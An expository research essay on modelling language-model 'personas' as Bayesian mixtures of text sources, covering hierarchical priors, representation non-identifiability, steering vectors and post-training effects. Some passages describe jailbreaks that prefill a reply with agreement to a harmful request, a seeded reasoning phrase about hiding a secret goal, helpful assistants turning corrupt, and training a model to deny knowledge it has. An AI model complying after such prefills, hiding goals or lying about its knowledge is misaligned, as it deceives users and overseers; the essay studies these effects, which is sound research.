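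A character can change without being replaced by another. *The persona selection model* considers stories in which an assistant is genuinely helpful at first and later becomes corrupt. Suppose that 1% of stories about helpful assistants end this way and that the two kinds of story read identically until the turn. However much helpful text the model has read, the correct probability that the assistant will become corrupt is still 1%. A probe that found only a helpful persona would miss this possibility. To detect it, one would have to sample many long continuations and count how often the character changes.

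### Personas that overlap

The dice and Markov chains in Yan and colleagues' main experiments came from three sources that a network could soon tell apart. Ray and colleagues expect the sources of real text to overlap to different degrees, some almost completely and others barely. They therefore expect a hierarchy, in which a model has weights on groups of similar sources as well as on the sources within each group.

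When sources form a hierarchy, an observer can be sure of the group and know almost nothing about which member of it produced the data. For example, a coin may be one of four equally common types, with heads probabilities of 0.18, 0.22, 0.78 and 0.82. After ten heads and two tails, the odds that it belongs to the upper pair are more than 45,000 to one. Within that pair, however, the 0.82 type has a probability of only 52%, and reaching odds of 99 to 1 between the two types takes about 900 flips on average. Whether the observer "knows the source" therefore depends on how finely the sources are divided, and there is no agreed way to divide personas.

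In the online discussion *What is a good mathematical framing for 'personas'?*, one commenter proposes defining personas as the meaningfully distinct contexts or processes that generate text, where a distinction counts if it improves prediction. By this definition, "Wikipedia article" is a persona. The commenter later restricts the term to humanlike sources, since an automated weather station would otherwise qualify. The definition doesn't specify how much a distinction must improve prediction, so it would not settle whether 0.78 and 0.82 are one persona or two. The discussion also cautions against assuming that whatever identifies a document's context also shapes a model's goals, beliefs and values.

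If personas form a continuum, no finite list can include them all. When a coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1, every exact bias has probability zero, and only ranges of biases have positive probability. Ray and colleagues note that their geometric picture would then need infinitely many cones. For coins, the numbers of heads and tails can replace the list because they contain everything relevant, but nobody has found such a short summary for people.

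Dębowski suggests that even a book's topic may need an unlimited description, and gives a simple process with this property. Before the text begins, fair coin flips settle an endless list of yes-or-no facts. Each token then gives the number of one fact and its answer, with fact $k$ chosen with probability proportional to $1/k^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is greater than 1. The number of facts that a reader can infer, counting from the first without gaps, grows roughly as the text length to the power $1/\alpha$, so the reader keeps learning about the source without ever fully identifying it. With $\alpha = 2$, a hundred times as much text reveals about ten times as many facts.

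Dębowski suspects that natural language is similar, partly because the number of distinct word-like strings in Shakespeare's plays grows roughly as a power of the text's length. But the theorem behind this argument only establishes that the number of inferable facts can't be much larger than the number of such strings. The number of facts could therefore also grow quickly, but the string counts don't show that it does.

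Researchers can still measure broad persona groups if they check that the results don't depend on which personas they list. Adding a source should not change the odds among the existing ones. To test this, they could read weights for three personas from a model's activations, then add a fourth, perhaps one similar to the first, and fit the weights again. If the odds among the original three changed substantially, at least one set of weights was not a posterior.

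### Near-optimal predictions and different representations

Researchers can measure how close small transformers come to the lowest possible loss on their training mixture. Nobody knows that minimum for a large language model. Even if a model's loss were known to be very close to the minimum, that alone would not show how the model represents its sources.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied the representation just before a network calculates its output probabilities. If two networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their representations use all the available dimensions, then an invertible linear map turns one representation into the other. A belief that is linearly readable in one network would then be linearly readable in the other. Nielsen and colleagues proved that this guarantee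 fails when the probabilities are only nearly the same.

Their proof constructs two networks that agree on the most likely answer but arrange the answers differently in space. Making the output vectors longer makes both networks more confident, so the divergence between their predictions shrinks towards zero. Their representations stay fixed, and no linear map relates them. Nielsen and colleagues also found image classifiers with similar performance but substantially different representations.

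The construction requires near-certain predictions, but the next word of a text is often uncertain, so the construction may be a poor guide to language models. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks also had more similar representations. Still, the theorem means that low loss alone doesn't establish a particular belief geometry. Yan and colleagues' theory doesn't establish one from low loss either, because it proves that their four properties of activations are enough for later layers to make near-Bayesian predictions, but not that good predictions require those properties. Researchers could measure how much the geometry varies in practice by training several networks on the same data, aligning them linearly, and checking whether a probe for one still works on another.

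Successful steering leaves a similar ambiguity. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a persona vector $v$ that researchers add to a model's activations. For small changes, the effect on the output is approximately $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes how sensitive the output is to each activation. If some other vector $v_0$ has no effect, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

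$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and infinitely many vectors steer equally well. They would give different readings, however, if a researcher used them to measure how much of the persona an activation contains. Testing the vectors in many contexts should narrow the choice, since a direction with no effect in one context may have an effect in another.

### Rewards instead of predictions

Pre-training rewards a network for accurate probabilities, while post-training often rewards it for good answers. If a network that has learned the mixture of the 0.8 coin and the fair coin is then trained to earn a point for each correct guess, its best strategy is to answer "heads" every time, because heads is always at least as likely as tails. After H, H, T, H, the exact predictor gives heads a probability of 0.69, while a network that has learned this strategy gives it 1. The weight on the 0.8 coin implied by that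 output is (1 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1.67, which can't be a probability. The network's activations might still contain the correct posterior, but it can no longer be calculated from the outputs.

Fine-tuning on example dialogues is less disruptive, because the network still learns to predict text and only the data change. One can then describe the result as a posterior with a new prior. *The persona selection model* discusses this view and cites several observations that fit it poorly, besides the coin toss described earlier. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the start of a plain-text list of instructions for making anthrax, with no user or assistant in the text, it always changes the subject. A pure predictor of documents would continue the list. Model comparisons have also found some internal features that exist only after post-training, although one study put them at under 1% of the total.

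Other evidence suggests that much of the predictor remains. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. Most of the competing theories can explain both this and the anthrax example, so neither settles how the model works. The persona account needs advance criteria for when the Assistant's traits should "leak" into other text, because otherwise any departure from prediction could count as a leak.

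*The persona selection model* also describes how post-training could separate persona choice from evidence. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the weight on Bob rises because Bob's answer earns the reward, although a question about the Olympics is hardly evidence that the assistant's knowledge stops in 2020. Asking next about an event in 2023 would help expose the switch, because a model that had inferred it was Bob should be unable to answer that question either.

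The finished assistant may also match none of the personas in the pre-training text. Minder and colleagues describe the usual assistant as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers, which differs from uncertainty about which speaker is present. Suppose one persona is honest and rude, and another is dishonest and polite. A model that gives each a weight of one half should settle on one of them over a long reply, so some replies will be honest and rude and others dishonest and polite. A patchwork could be honest and polite every time. Long samples would reveal the difference, even if the average level of each trait looked the same at the first word. For inference, such an assistant is a new source, and weights on the old personas could describe it badly.

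### Text that the model wrote itself

During training on a known mixture, every token comes from the active source and is evidence about it. In a dialogue, the model writes much of the context. As explained earlier, an exact predictor's average weight on each source should stay the same while it generates text, but its weight in any single run changes. If the 0.8 coin and the fair coin are equally likely at the start, about half of the long continuations will end with the predictor nearly certain of the 0.8 coin and half with it nearly certain of the fair one, even though no outside evidence has arrived. The final weight describes which source the predictor has come to imitate and doesn't indicate who wrote the prompt.

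The effect is stronger if the model always picks its most probable token. With these two coins, it will pick heads every time, and each head multiplies the odds on the 0.8 coin by 1.6. Ten heads raise the weight on that coin from 0.5 to 0.99. Twenty heads would raise it to 0.99 even if the coin had produced only 1% of the training sequences. An observer who knew the model chose the tokens this way would not update on them.

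People can deliberately insert words into a model's output that suggest a particular character. *The persona selection model* describes jailbreaks that make a reply begin with agreement to a harmful request, and the model then tends to keep complying. In another example, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, and the model went on to mention making paperclips. Both results fit the idea that a model infers a character from its own earlier words. That inference is correct only if the character produced those words, but in both cases someone else supplied them.

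To separate these effects, researchers could give a model a short, ambiguous text, let it write many continuations, and after each one ask it who probably wrote the original text. The answers should be equally uncertain in every run, because the continuations contain no new information about that author. If the answers instead varied with the persona the model happened to adopt, its apparent belief about the author would partly reflect its own sampling.
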